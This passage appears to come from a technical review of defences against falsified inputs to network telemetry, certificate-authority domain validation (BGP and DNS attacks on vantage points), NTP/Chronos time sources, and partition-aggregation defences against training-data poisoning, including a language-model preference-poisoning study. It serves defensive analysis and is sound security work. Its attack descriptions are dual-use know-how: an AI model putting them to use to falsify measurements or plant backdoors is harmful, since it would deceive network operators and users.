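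This also limits what the second theorem implies about attacks. The theorem assumes that a wrong input affects the same share of links in a network of any size. But a false input about one pair of sites affects roughly the same number of links whatever the network's size, so in a larger network it affects a smaller share and is easier to hide.

Some false demands match the counters and so go undetected, like the false readings that fit the equations in network tomography. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, site A sends 100 units to D, and B sends 100 to E. If the demand table instead shows A sending 100 to E and B sending 100 to D, every link should still carry the same load. They use this to explain why nobody can work out the demand from the counters alone, but an attacker could also exploit the same ambiguity.

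Large networks allow many such changes. The paper's example network of 150 routers has 10,000 demand entries but only about 1,500 counters. Each counter provides at most one equation, so there are at least 8,500 independent ways to change the demand without changing the expected reading of any counter. The only other limit on these changes is that no demand entry may become negative. The attacker needs access to the demand data and some knowledge of the routes, but does not need to capture a router.

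The attack may become visible once the controller acts on the false table. The controller would calculate new paths for traffic that does not exist, and the real traffic might then no longer match the expected loads. CrossCheck could detect the mismatch at its next run, but only after the controller had made a bad decision. An attacker who could update the false table after each change might continue for longer.

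### Attackers who control routers or the telemetry database

Suppose an attacker has captured router X and wants to falsify the load on its link to Y. The attacker fully controls one of the five votes, X's counter for the link, and partly controls two others. X's flow estimate uses one of X's counters in about a third of its random choices, and the load calculated from demand depends on X's forwarding table, which X could misreport. Y's counter and Y's flow estimate are unaffected.

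If X falsifies only its counters, it should be outvoted by about three to one. If it also reports a false forwarding table, the demand estimate could agree with its false counters and make the vote close, although the table can only move expected load from one path to another. Krentsel and colleagues tested routers that reported no forwarding table, but not routers that reported a false one.

For topology, X controls two of the five signals on each of its links. It cannot make a cut link appear to be working, because Y's two signals and the missing traffic would outvote it. It could make a working link appear to be down by reporting it as down and sending no traffic over it, but someone who controls the router could switch the link off anyway.

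An attacker would gain more by keeping the link up, forwarding most of the traffic and secretly dropping the rest. *Detecting and Isolating Malicious Routers* (Mızrak, Cheng and colleagues, 2006) explains how a captured router's neighbours can detect this. If traffic goes from router 1 through router 2 to router 3, an operator can compare what router 1 sent with what router 3 received, without relying on router 2. CrossCheck already collects the counters needed for this comparison. But two captured routers next to each other can report false readings that agree, so Mızrak and colleagues measure an attacker's strength by how many adjacent routers on a path the attacker controls. The neighbours also can't check traffic that starts at a captured router, because that router can change it before it reaches an uncompromised one.

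Byte counts also cannot show whether the right packets arrived. *Using Conservation of Flow as a Security Mechanism in Network Protocols* (Hughes, Aura and Bishop, 2000) showed that an attacker could defeat WATCHERS, an early protocol that used conservation of flow to find misbehaving routers, because it did not sufficiently verify the assumptions behind that rule. A router that replaced each packet with a false one of the same size would satisfy all of CrossCheck's equations. This does not matter for capacity planning, but it means that a passing score is not evidence that the routers are behaving correctly.

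CrossCheck is probably weakest against an attacker who falsifies the demand and the counters together. Suppose the attacker lowers a demand entry by 50 units, and the traffic for that entry takes one path through four routers. To hide the change, the attacker also has to subtract 50 from eight counters: two on each of the three links between the routers, one where the traffic enters the network, and one where it leaves. Those counters are spread across all four routers, so an attacker who captures routers one at a time would find this hard.

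An attack would be much easier for someone who could change the database where CrossCheck stores all its telemetry. Krentsel and colleagues kept this database separate from the control software so that one bug would not affect both, which should also help against an intruder. But all the counters and forwarding tables still pass through one system, so CrossCheck has many measurements but only one collector. If the routers signed their readings, an intruder in the database could at most delete some of them.

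The simulations do not cover a coordinated attack, in which the attacker chooses false counters to match the false demand. Krentsel and colleagues removed 10 per cent of demand and corrupted counters at random, and CrossCheck still detected every case because random errors only create more mismatches. If the repair counted the demand input as a vote, a coordinated attack would be easier, because the input being checked would support the false counters.

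### Poisoning the calibration and forcing false alarms

CrossCheck sets both thresholds using data from a period that the operator believes to be normal, and an attacker could try to influence that period. The cutoff is especially vulnerable because it depends on the single lowest score. If an attacker reduced the share of matching links to 50 per cent for one interval, and the operator left that interval in the data, the cutoff would drop to just below 50 per cent. The attacker could later spoil about 250 links out of 1,000 instead of 35.

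A careful operator would probably notice such a sudden drop. Increasing the mismatches slightly every day would be harder to notice, as with the gradual poisoning of the Abilene detector, and would also raise the tolerance for each link. The attacker might not have to falsify anything, since real traffic that made the controller change routes often could increase the mismatches.

The operator could ignore the lowest 1 per cent of scores when setting the cutoff, which would stop a single bad interval from lowering it. But if those scores were genuine, CrossCheck would raise about three false alarms a day with a check every five minutes. It would be better to have an engineer explain each unusually low score before accepting the calibration.

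An attacker could also cause false alarms by making routers withhold their forwarding tables. Judging by the simulations, five routers in a network of 100 might be enough. Krentsel and colleagues suggest skipping the check when tables are missing, since this fault is easy to detect. That is reasonable for a rare bug, but an attacker could withhold tables to switch off the check just before sending a false demand. It would be safer to alert an engineer and limit how much the controller may change in the meantime.

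### An earlier design and a simpler score

Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2024) proposed an earlier version of CrossCheck, called Hodor, in *The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs*. Hodor compared the counters at the two ends of each link and, if they differed by more than about 2 per cent, treated the link's load as unknown. It then calculated the load using conservation of flow. In their example, router B receives an unknown load *x* and another 23 units, and sends out 75 and 24, so *x* = 75 + 24 − 23 = 76.

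Hodor accepts two counters that are wrong in the same way, because they agree. Krentsel and colleagues left such correlated errors as an open question in 2024, and CrossCheck's extra votes partly address them. Hodor also checks demand only where traffic enters and leaves the network, which gives two equations for each router, or 24 equations for Abilene's 144 demand entries. In an early test, it still detected 99.2 per cent of cases with two entries missing and all cases with three or more missing.

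Two features of Hodor might be worth restoring to defend against an attacker. Hodor repaired the counters without using the demand, so a false demand could not affect the counters used to check it. Restoring this would probably cause more false alarms, given how much the demand vote helped in the GÉANT tests. Hodor also included active probes to check whether a link could carry traffic. A captured router could treat probes better than other packets, but an attacker who had changed only the database would have to falsify the probe results as well.

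Cisco patented a different approach that checks the quality of telemetry without comparing sources. *Assessing Data Fidelity in a Machine Learning-Based Network Assurance System* (Vasseur, Kolar and colleagues, 2022) describes a score that falls when values are missing, late or outside their expected range. In one live network, for example, 90 to 100 per cent of the values for a radio's channel were missing for about two months. After scoring the data, the system checks whether low scores correlate with poor performance by a trained model, and adjusts how the network collects the data.

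The score would help an operator notice an attacker who blocks or delays reports. It would not detect the doubled demand in Google's database if the figures arrived on time and stayed within their normal range. An operator could also use the score to decide whether CrossCheck has enough telemetry to give a meaningful verdict. Krentsel and colleagues note that CrossCheck could be extended to give no verdict when too many readings are missing or corrupt, but the version they tested labels every input correct or incorrect.

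## Certificate checks and network time from many independent sources

One system in this section determines who may receive a security certificate for a website, and the other sets computers' clocks. Neither uses machine learning. Both compare independent sources spread across the internet. Their designers expected deliberate attackers, whereas CrossCheck's designers were looking for software bugs. Researchers have since found ways to bypass both by influencing which sources each system consulted.

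### How a false route deceives a certificate authority

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate, which ties its domain name to a cryptographic key and is signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. An attacker with a certificate for someone else's domain can impersonate the website and read what visitors send to it.

Before signing a certificate, the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. It typically gives the applicant a random value to put in a file on the website, then fetches the file. It has to use an unencrypted connection, because the website may not have a certificate yet.

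This check is a measurement, and an attacker can falsify it by changing the route the authority's request takes. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) lets a network announce that traffic for someone else's block of addresses should be sent to it. If the attacker announces the same block as the victim, every other network chooses between the two routes, so the false one usually attracts traffic from only part of the internet. If the authority is in that part, its request goes to the attacker's server, which supplies the expected file. The false route needs to last only a few minutes for the attacker to get a certificate that browsers everywhere will accept.

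A request from another part of the internet would still reach the real website, where the file is missing. An authority can therefore repeat the check from several vantage points (places in the network from which it takes measurements) and sign only if it finds the file from enough of them.

Checking from several vantage points does not help if the attacker announces a smaller address block inside the victim's block. Routers prefer the more specific route, so almost the whole internet follows it and every vantage point reaches the attacker. Such an announcement is easier to notice, and it does not work against the smallest blocks that networks accept, which have 256 addresses.

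### Let's Encrypt's three remote vantage points

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, introduced these checks in February 2020 and believed it was the first authority to do so at scale (Aas, McCarney and Shoemaker, 2020, *Multi-Perspective Validation Improves Domain Validation Security*). The main account of the system is *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt* (Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2021).

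Let's Encrypt already had primary vantage points in Denver and Salt Lake City, and used one of them for each check. It added three remote ones in Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt, all in Amazon data centres. It signs a certificate only if the primary vantage point and at least two of the three remote ones find the file. An intruder who took over all the Amazon machines could therefore block certificates, but could not obtain a false one without also deceiving the primary.

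The researchers tested this by announcing false routes on the real internet for addresses they controlled, using 62 combinations of victim, attacker and location. They also simulated attacks by 1,000 randomly chosen networks on real customers' domains. The simulation column below shows the share of attacking networks that could not deceive Let's Encrypt about the median domain.

| Who must find the file | Real attacks stopped | Simulated attackers stopped, median domain |
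|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 48% | 62% |
| Primary and two of three remote | 67% | 94% |
| Primary and all three remote | 94% | 98% |

In about a quarter of the real attacks, one remote vantage point reached the legitimate website, but the quorum rule allowed Let's Encrypt to ignore that vantage point's result. Under this rule, the extra vantage points provided much less protection than they could have.

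The two columns measure different things. The median is a poor guide to the most vulnerable domains, and the real attacks came from a few places, one of them very well connected. In the simulation, the least resilient tenth of domains could originally resist at most 10 per cent of attackers. With the three remote vantage points, this 10th-percentile figure rose to 51 per cent.

Birge-Lee and colleagues also checked whether the remote vantage points used different routes. They traced the routes to about 192,000 domains and listed the networks each route crossed. For 20 per cent of the domains, the list was the same from all three vantage points. Ohio and Oregon had the same list for 39 per cent of domains, compared with 28 per cent for Ohio and Frankfurt. If two vantage points use the same route, an attacker who deceives one will often deceive the other.

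Adding more vantage points soon stopped helping much. In the simulation, a fourth remote vantage point, in Paris, raised the median from 94 to 97.5 per cent, but a fifth, in Singapore, raised it only to 97.7. The researchers recommended adding one vantage point, at a cost of roughly $100 a month.

### Certificates refused by mistake

The quorum allowed one failure because honest applicants sometimes fail a check too. Over 20 days in September 2020, Let's Encrypt temporarily refused about 1 per cent of certificates each day because of the remote checks. Many applicants succeeded when they tried again. By the end of the period, about 240,000 of the 36.8 million certificates (0.65 per cent) remained unsigned for this reason.

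More than half of the disagreements between vantage points involved the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into addresses. A domain usually has several name servers that answer DNS queries, and some had not yet received the latest changes. Other checks failed because a firewall accepted only the authority's older addresses, or because a protective service misidentified the simultaneous requests as an attack.

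The failures were far from independent. Allowing one failure halved the refusal rate, so about 2 per cent of certificates must have had at least one failed remote check, and about half of those at least two. If the three vantage points had failed independently, with the same 2 per cent of certificates having at least one failure, only about 0.013 per cent would have had two or more. They failed together because the cause was usually at the applicant's end, where the same firewall would have blocked any extra vantage points too.

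### The rules for all public authorities

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and software makers, requires these checks. Version 2.2.8 of its *Latest Baseline Requirements*, from June 2026, raises the number of remote vantage points in steps.

| From | Remote vantage points | May disagree with the primary | An attacker must deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | At least 2 | 1 | Primary and 1 remote |
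| 15 March 2026 | At least 3 | 1 | Primary and 2 remote |
| 15 June 2026 | At least 4 | 1 | Primary and 3 remote |
| 15 December 2026 | At least 5 | 1 | Primary and 4 remote |

The last column assumes that an authority uses the minimum number. From March to September 2025, authorities had to make the remote checks but could still sign if the checks failed.

This quorum is much stricter than a majority. The strictness suits a certificate authority because an honest applicant who is refused can usually retry, while accepting a false one can put every visitor to the website at risk. It is less suitable for a controller that needs an estimate every few minutes, because a missing answer can be as harmful as a wrong one. Attackers can also exploit the strictness by blocking two remote checks, which is enough to block the certificate.

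An authority with six or more remote vantage points may ignore disagreement from two of them. With six, an attacker has to deceive four, which is easier than deceiving four out of five if the original five are kept. An authority that adds a sixth should therefore still allow only one disagreement, or it may reduce its security.

Vantage points must be at least 500 kilometres apart, and those that agree with the primary one must span the territories of at least two regional internet registries. They must not share cached DNS answers, because one corrupted answer could mislead them all. They are all allowed to rent machines from the same cloud company, so a fault at that company could still affect every remote check.

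The rules allow any number of attempts, although each one must start from the beginning. They limit the lifetime of a false certificate to 200 days, a maximum that took effect in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

### A larger test with real routes

The 2025 deadline brought several hundred authorities under a requirement that only two had previously met voluntarily. To help them choose locations, Birge-Lee, Brown and colleagues launched nearly 1,500 real attacks on their own addresses, as described in *A Framework to Evaluate MPIC Security using Real-World BGP Announcements* (2025). MPIC, or multi-perspective issuance corroboration, is the Forum's name for these checks. The researchers' system, MarcoPolo, used 106 vantage points at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. For each attack, it announced the victim's and the attacker's routes at the same time,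 waited five minutes, and recorded which server each vantage point reached.

These records let the researchers calculate how any set of vantage points would have voted, without repeating the attacks. The best sets stopped over 87 per cent of the attacks. This is better evidence than the 2021 simulation, because simulated internet routes are often wrong. But 106 locations allow about 101 million sets of five, and the researchers chose the best sets using the same attacks they used to measure performance, so the result is probably slightly too favourable. All the victims and attackers were also in one hosting company's data centres, so the result may not apply equally to other networks.

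The best sets often had several vantage points in the same region, despite the advice to spread them out, because the authority can sign a certificate even when one vantage point disagrees. Suppose an authority has one vantage point in each of five regions, and an attacker can deceive all of them except the one nearest the victim. The authority ignores that disagreement and signs. With two vantage points in the victim's region, both would disagree and the authority would refuse. A good set therefore needs enough vantage points near each likely victim that the number the attacker can't deceive exceeds the number of disagreements the quorum allows.

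MarcoPolo's results also depended on how cloud companies route traffic. Some keep traffic on their own network for as long as possible before handing it to another. Their data centres on different continents may then send traffic out through the same exit, in which case the distance between them adds little independence.

### Forcing every vantage point to use the same name server

The 2021 study of Let's Encrypt did not cover attacks on DNS. In *Let's Downgrade Let's Encrypt*, Dai, Shulman and Waidner (2021) used DNS to bypass the vote.

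Each vantage point queries one of the domain's name servers at random. Suppose a domain has three name servers, close to the average, and an attacker can forge answers from one of them. The primary vantage point has a one-in-three chance of choosing that server, and the chance that at least two of the three remote vantage points also choose it is 7 in 27. Both happen about 8.6 per cent of the time. An attacker who could keep trying would have a better than even chance of succeeding within eight attempts, so random choice provides only modest protection unless the authority limits retries.

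The attackers found a way to remove the randomness. They watched the queries to their own name servers and learned that the vantage points avoided a server for more than ten minutes if it took longer than 400 milliseconds to answer or failed to answer two or three times in a row. This is a sensible way to avoid slow servers, but it lets anyone who can cause a few lost answers influence the choice of server.

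The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker makes every name server except one appear unreliable to each vantage point. Let's Encrypt used a small, fixed set of vantage points, so the attacker can prepare this in advance.
2. The attacker requests a certificate for the victim's domain. All the vantage points now consult the remaining name server.
3. The attacker diverts traffic for that server and gives every vantage point the same false answer.

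An attacker can cause the losses by exploiting rate limiting, a protection that makes a name server ignore anyone who sends too many queries. The attacker sends many queries under a vantage point's address, so the server starts to ignore the real vantage point. The lost answers are an induced measurement, because the server really has stopped responding to it.

Dai and colleagues found that they could limit Let's Encrypt to a single name server when it checked 24.53 per cent of a million domains that had its certificates. For about 108,000 domains, or 10.6 per cent, they could complete the attack by also diverting traffic for that server. To avoid harming anyone, they attacked the real Let's Encrypt only with a domain of their own, and tested the other domains against a copy of its system whose certificates no browser would trust. They found other major certificate authorities equally vulnerable.

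The test diverted traffic by announcing a smaller address block, which the vantage points were not designed to detect. An attacker who could do this to the website's own addresses would not need to attack the name servers. The elimination step matters most when the website's addresses are well protected but one of its name servers is not, because the attacker can then force every vantage point to use that name server.

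### What would repair the choice of name server

Dai and colleagues told Let's Encrypt about the attack. Their conference slides, *Lets Attack Lets Encrypt*, recommend choosing vantage points unpredictably from a large set and choosing at random among all of a domain's name servers, including slow ones. The second change would cause more failed lookups when a server really was broken, but it would stop attackers from using poor performance to control the choice. It is unclear whether Let's Encrypt made either change, and the Forum's rules do not cover how vantage points choose name servers.

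DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS answers, so a false name server cannot forge an answer for a domain that uses it. The CA/Browser Forum has also required certificate authorities to check these signatures since 15 March 2026. *Ballot SC100* (2026), which the Forum's members approved in August, clarified that only the primary vantage point has to do so. That should be enough against forged answers, because the primary can veto the certificate even if every remote vantage point accepts a forged answer.

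However, few domains are likely to benefit soon. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) described DNSSEC use among domains with certificates as fairly low when it introduced the requirement. Owners of domains without DNSSEC can monitor public certificate logs for certificates they did not request, but this detects a false certificate only after an authority has signed it.

### How a computer sets its clock

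Browsers check a certificate's dates against the computer's clock, and DNSSEC signatures also have expiry dates. Telemetry also needs accurate clocks. If one router's clock is 15 milliseconds ahead of another's, any one-way delay measured between them is wrong by 15 milliseconds. In the network tomography example, an error of that size was enough to make the wrong link appear to be at fault.

Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The computer notes when it sends a request (*t*₁) and receives the reply (*t*₄). The server notes when it receives the request (*t*₂) and sends the reply (*t*₃). The computer then calculates

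offset = ((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄))/2 and delay = (*t*₄ − *t*₁) − (*t*₃ − *t*₂).

Suppose the four times are 0, 120, 121 and 41 milliseconds. The offset is (120 + 80)/2 = 100, so the server's clock is about 100 milliseconds ahead, and the messages spent 40 milliseconds on the network. The calculation assumes that each direction took 20 milliseconds. If one direction took all 40, the offset would be wrong by 20, so the true value lies between 80 and 120 milliseconds.

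An attacker on the path who delays the reply by 60 milliseconds changes *t*₄ to 101. The measured offset falls to 70, and a signature on the message would not reveal the change. But the measured delay rises to 100, so the interval becomes 20 to 120 and still contains the true offset. Apart from small clock errors, only a server or a message with false times can produce an interval that excludes the true offset.

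### Marzullo's method

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Keith Marzullo devised a way to combine such intervals by finding the range that lies inside the largest number of them. Suppose server A gives 80 to 120, server B gives 95 to 125, and a false server C gives 395 to 405. The method sorts the six endpoints and goes through them in order, adding one to a count when an interval starts and subtracting one when it ends.

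| Endpoint | Event | Intervals now open |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | A starts | 1 |
| 95 | B starts | 2 |
| 120 | A ends | 1 |
| 125 | B ends | 0 |
| 395 | C starts | 1 |
| 405 | C ends | 0 |

The count is highest between 95 and 120, so the method selects that range and discards C. The midpoint is 107.5. Averaging the three servers' midpoints would have given about 203.

If a fourth server, D, honestly gives 80 to 100, three intervals overlap between 95 and 100, and the estimate becomes more precise. If D falsely gives 118 to 122, three intervals overlap between 118 and 120. The midpoint rises to 119 but stays within the range where A and B overlap. If D instead repeats C's false interval, there are two servers on each side, and the method cannot tell which pair is right because, like the median, it needs a majority of honest servers.

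NTP uses a modified version of this method to reject bad servers before it combines the times from the rest. But an ordinary computer usually queries only a few servers, and an attacker on the paths to most of them can supply a false majority.

### Chronos draws a new sample each time

Deutsch, Rozen Schiff and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing (Network) Time Travel with Chronos*, proposed using hundreds of servers without querying them all every time. At each update, Chronos picks a small random sample from its pool. With a sample of 15, it works as follows:

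1. It sorts the 15 offsets and discards the five lowest and the five highest.
2. It checks that the remaining five are close together and that their average is close to the computer's own clock.
3. If both conditions hold, it adjusts the clock by the average. Otherwise it draws a new sample.
4. After several failures, it queries the whole pool, discards the lowest and highest thirds, and uses the average of the rest.

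With at most five false servers in the sample, every remaining value lies between honest ones. With six to nine, some false values may remain, but at least one honest value also remains, and the false values must be close to it to pass the check. An attacker needs ten false servers to fill all five places.

Deutsch and colleagues estimated that even a powerful attacker would need more than 20 years on average to shift a clock by 100 milliseconds. The estimate assumes that false servers are a limited minority of the pool and that the attacker cannot influence the random draw. A simple calculation shows how much the result depends on the attacker's share of the pool. It assumes one sample of 15 servers per hour from a large pool, and leaves out repeat samples and queries to the whole pool.

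| Share of the pool that is false | Chance of at least ten false servers in a sample | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One seventh | 0.0005% | 21 years |
| One quarter | 0.08% | 52 days |
| One third | 0.85% | 5 days |
| One half | 15% | 7 hours |
| Two thirds | 62% | Under 2 hours |

A single bad sample might not move the clock by the full 100 milliseconds, because the new time must also be close to the old one. But the protection comes from the makeup of the pool, since the same sampling rule fails within hours if half the servers are false.

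*A Secure Selection and Filtering Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol* (Rozen Schiff, Dolev and colleagues, 2024), published in February 2024, specifies the method under a new name, Khronos. The specification is informational, not a standard. Khronos runs as a watchdog beside ordinary NTP, which continues to set the clock unless the two disagree too much. Meier and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for Blink, with a fast driver and a slower supervisor.

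### Filling the pool with false servers

Chronos gradually builds a pool of hundreds of time servers by asking DNS every hour for the addresses behind pool.ntp.org, a public directory of these servers. *Pitfalls of Provably Secure Systems in Internet* (Jeitner, Shulman and Waidner, 2020) describes an attack on this step, in which a false DNS answer directs the computer to servers under the attacker's control.

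One false answer can be enough because it can list many more addresses than an honest one. Suppose each honest answer adds four servers, and the attacker succeeds at the eleventh lookup with an answer that lists 80. The pool then has 40 honest servers and 80 false ones, so two thirds of it is false and the attacker would control most samples. The attacker can also mark the answer as valid for several days, so that later lookups return the stored copy and add no more honest servers.

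The repeated lookups also give the attacker more chances. If each lookup had an independent 2 per cent chance of returning a false answer, the chance of at least one false answer in 24 lookups would be 38 per cent. Collecting more sources can therefore make the system less secure if one successful attack can add many false sources. Chronos was designed to resist attackers on the path to time servers, but this attacker does not need to be on the path to any of them.

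The security estimate was correct for a pool that was already mostly honest. To keep the pool mostly honest, a computer could accept at most four new servers from each answer and refuse answers with unusually long lifetimes. In the example, the pool would then have contained 40 honest servers and four from the false answer, which would have made up about 9 per cent of the total. DNSSEC could prevent forged answers if the directory used it, but a computer needs roughly the right time to check the signatures, so one with a badly wrong clock could have trouble getting started.

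An attacker could also openly offer time servers to the public directory. Limits on DNS answers would not exclude these servers, because the directory itself would list them. The directory or the computer's operator would have to limit how many servers one organisation can supply.

### Protecting the choice of collectors

In both attacks, the system counted the votes correctly, but the attacker had already changed where the votes came from. Blink had the same weakness because malicious flows could gradually take over its sample.

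Let's Encrypt's small, fixed set of vantage points let an attacker prepare, which is an argument for choosing unpredictably from a large set. Chronos did this, but admitted servers without enough checks. Stricter checks can conflict with keeping the set large. A network operator's own collectors are easier to manage, since the operator can keep a signed list of them and require an engineer to approve additions. The controller can then choose at random from that list without giving outsiders a way onto it.

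Automatically dropping slow collectors improves performance, but it lets an attacker remove honest collectors by delaying their traffic. A safer rule would count a slow collector as missing and still base the quorum on the full list. If the operator has seven collectors and requires five reports, an attacker who silences three can stop automatic changes but cannot get one approved with the remaining four. The services that collectors consult should have the same redundancy, because seven collectors that look up their targets through one name server can all report the same false value.

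## Requiring separately trained estimators to agree

Let's Encrypt and Chronos take votes among measurements. An operator can also take a vote among models, each trained on data from different collectors. A collector that supplies false training data then corrupts only the model trained on it, and the other models can outvote that one. This defence works only if the models fail separately, but experiments show that independently written programs often fail together, and so do language models.

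### How nine models outvote two corrupted ones

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the method as a defence against poisoning:

1. The software computes a hash of each training record and uses it to put the record in one of several groups.
2. It trains one model on each group.
3. It gives every new input to all the models and accepts the most common answer.

The hash depends only on the record itself, so adding or removing a record changes one group and therefore at most one model.

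Suppose nine models classify some traffic, seven as an attack and two as harmless. Someone who corrupts one model can at most switch its vote, which shrinks the lead by two.

| Models corrupted | Votes for "attack" | Votes for "harmless" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | Attack |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | Attack |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Attack |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Harmless |

Two corrupted models cannot change the result, and three can. In general, if the winning answer has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the result is safe against

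⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2⌋

corrupted models, where the brackets mean rounding down. If ties go to the runner-up, the lead counts as one vote smaller. For a vote of 7 to 2, the answer is 2 in either case.

The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the whole method, and it requires no assumption about what the honest data look like. Training only has to produce the same model whenever it is given the same records. Levine and Feizi measure an attack by the number of records added or removed, and they count an altered record as two because its new hash may put it in a different group.

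However, the guarantee only means that poisoning cannot change the answer, which may be wrong even without poisoning. It also covers only the training data. All nine models receive the same live input, so one false reading can mislead them all.

### What the guarantee was worth in tests

Levine and Feizi tested the method on images. The last column of the table shows how many records an attacker could add or remove while at least half of the test images remained both correctly classified and provably safe.

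| Images | Training records | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Records tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| Animals and vehicles | 50,000 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
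| Animals and vehicles | 50,000 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

With more models, the lead can be larger, but each model has less training data. Digits are so easy to classify that 3,000 models trained on about 20 records each still reached 93 per cent accuracy together. On the harder images, adding models lowered the accuracy and weakened the guarantee. These results are old, and nine records in 50,000 is a very small attack compared with those in the earlier sections.

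Any defence may face a similar limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs *n* clean records to predict accurately, a training set of *N* records can tolerate at most a number of poisoned ones proportional to *N*/*n*. If 500 clean records are enough, a set of 50,000 could tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, splitting the data and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

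The original guarantee assumes that a single bad record is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change to alter each model's vote. If every model in the example required at least four changed labels, altering three votes would take at least twelve, and the guarantee would rise from two changed labels to eleven. On the animal and vehicle images, ten models analysed this way tolerated up to 26.5 per cent more changed labels than 1,000 models under the older calculation. An operator is much more likely to have ten groups of collectors than 1,000. But the result covers only false labels, and the main experiments used a mathematical idealisation of very wide neural networks.

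A vote can also give more protection than can be proved. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attacker manipulated a tenth of the data used to teach a small language model which answers people prefer. On one topic, the attack succeeded 35.7 per cent of the time against a single model and 1.49 per cent against a vote of 20 models. The basic guarantee for 20 models covers at most ten manipulated records, so it does not explain the lower success rate.

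### Assigning records by risk

Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, questioned whether spreading the records evenly is best. They scored each record for signs of poisoning, such as lying close to the boundary between the two classes or among records of the opposite class. Their best method sent all the riskiest records to one model, in effect sacrificing it, and spread the rest evenly.

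The researchers flipped between 2 and 11 per cent of the labels in a collection of emails. A single model found an average of 80.4 per cent of the target class. The risk-based method raised this by 2 percentage points, and ordinary hashing raised it by 1.4. When the attacker flipped 5 per cent of the labels or less, the risk-based methods did slightly worse on average than a single model. The researchers also tuned the warning signs separately for each type of attack, although a real operator would not know which type to expect.

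On a second dataset, about molecules, the vote did worse than the single model even when the poisoned records were identified exactly. The vote found 72.2 per cent of the target class, compared with 79.3 per cent for the single model. The poisoned records were concentrated in one or two regions of the data, so moving them left most of the models with little information about those regions.

Assigning records by risk also removes the guarantee, because each record's score depends on its neighbours. One planted record can change where other records go, and so affect several models.

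### Why the operator must split the data by collector

Hashing individual records to different models works against an attacker who can plant only a few records, but a corrupted collector can falsify everything it sends. Suppose nine collectors supply 9,000 records each, and the software splits them at random among nine models. Each model gets about 1,000 records from every collector, so the corrupted one supplies about a ninth of every model's training data. In Spelter and colleagues' experiments, one poisoned record in 20,000 was enough for a reliable backdoor. All nine models could therefore learn the same backdoor and agree on the wrong answer.

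If the software instead hashes the collector's name, all of a collector's records go to the same model. A vote of 7 to 2 is then safe against any two bad collectors, however many records they falsify. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the guarantee to any objects that an attacker may have poisoned, as long as the software divides them into groups that do not affect each other. Here each object is the entire output of one collector. Applying this result to network telemetry is an inference that still needs an experiment.

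The collector's name must be authentic, because a malicious collector could otherwise send records under several names and feed data to several models. Each router or collector should therefore sign its data, and the operator must control who can join, as the attack on Chronos's server pool showed.

Shared training steps can also break the separation between models. Levine and Feizi found and corrected this problem in code they had borrowed, which rescaled each group's images using averages from the entire training set and so let one record influence every model. Expressing each site's load as a fraction of the network-wide average would create the same problem.

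To defend against live attacks too, each model should take its current readings from its own collectors. A collector that supplies false data, whether during training or at run time, would then control only one vote. Nine models that all read the same database at run time lack this protection.

### Each model sees only part of the network

Splitting the training data by collector reduces accuracy more than splitting it at random. With a random split, each model has less data, but the data still come from the whole network. If collectors are at different sites, a model trained on one site's traffic may classify normal traffic from another site as abnormal. Uncorrupted models then disagree, which narrows the margin of the vote. One corrupted model can reverse a vote of 5 to 4, and two can reverse a vote of 6 to 3.

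Rare events are a bigger problem. If a new kind of flood has appeared at only one site, only the model trained on that site's data has learned to recognise it, and the other eight will outvote that model. A single model trained on all the data would have caught the flood.

The operator can reduce this drawback by giving each model a collector from every region. With three regions and nine collectors in each, 27 in total, all nine models get some data from every region, and a bad collector still feeds only one model. The collectors in a region must not all read the same routers.

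### What theory promises when some sources are hostile

An alternative is to combine all the data in one estimate but keep track of which source each record came from. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, worked out how accurate such an estimate can be. The task is to learn how common each of several categories is, such as the share of flows that belong to each application. Every source sends a batch of *k* samples. A fraction *ε* of the sources are hostile and may send anything, even after seeing the honest batches. The other sources draw their samples independently from distributions that differ from the true one by at most *η*. Given enough sources and a small enough *ε*, the error is at most proportional to

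*η* + *ε*/√*k*.

The error and *η* are both measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of categories. No method can improve on this error by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited sources.

For example, suppose half of all flows are video and a tenth of the collectors are hostile. Honest collectors that sample 100 flows each will typically count between 45 and 55 video flows. If the hostile collectors each report 100, the operator can spot and discard their reports. To blend in, they must report about 55, which moves the overall average by half a percentage point. With 10,000 flows per collector, the honest reports are ten times closer together, so the shift falls to 0.05 points. If the operator had pooled all the records without noting their sources, the attacker could have moved the average by 5 points, and the operator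 could not have detected it from the data.

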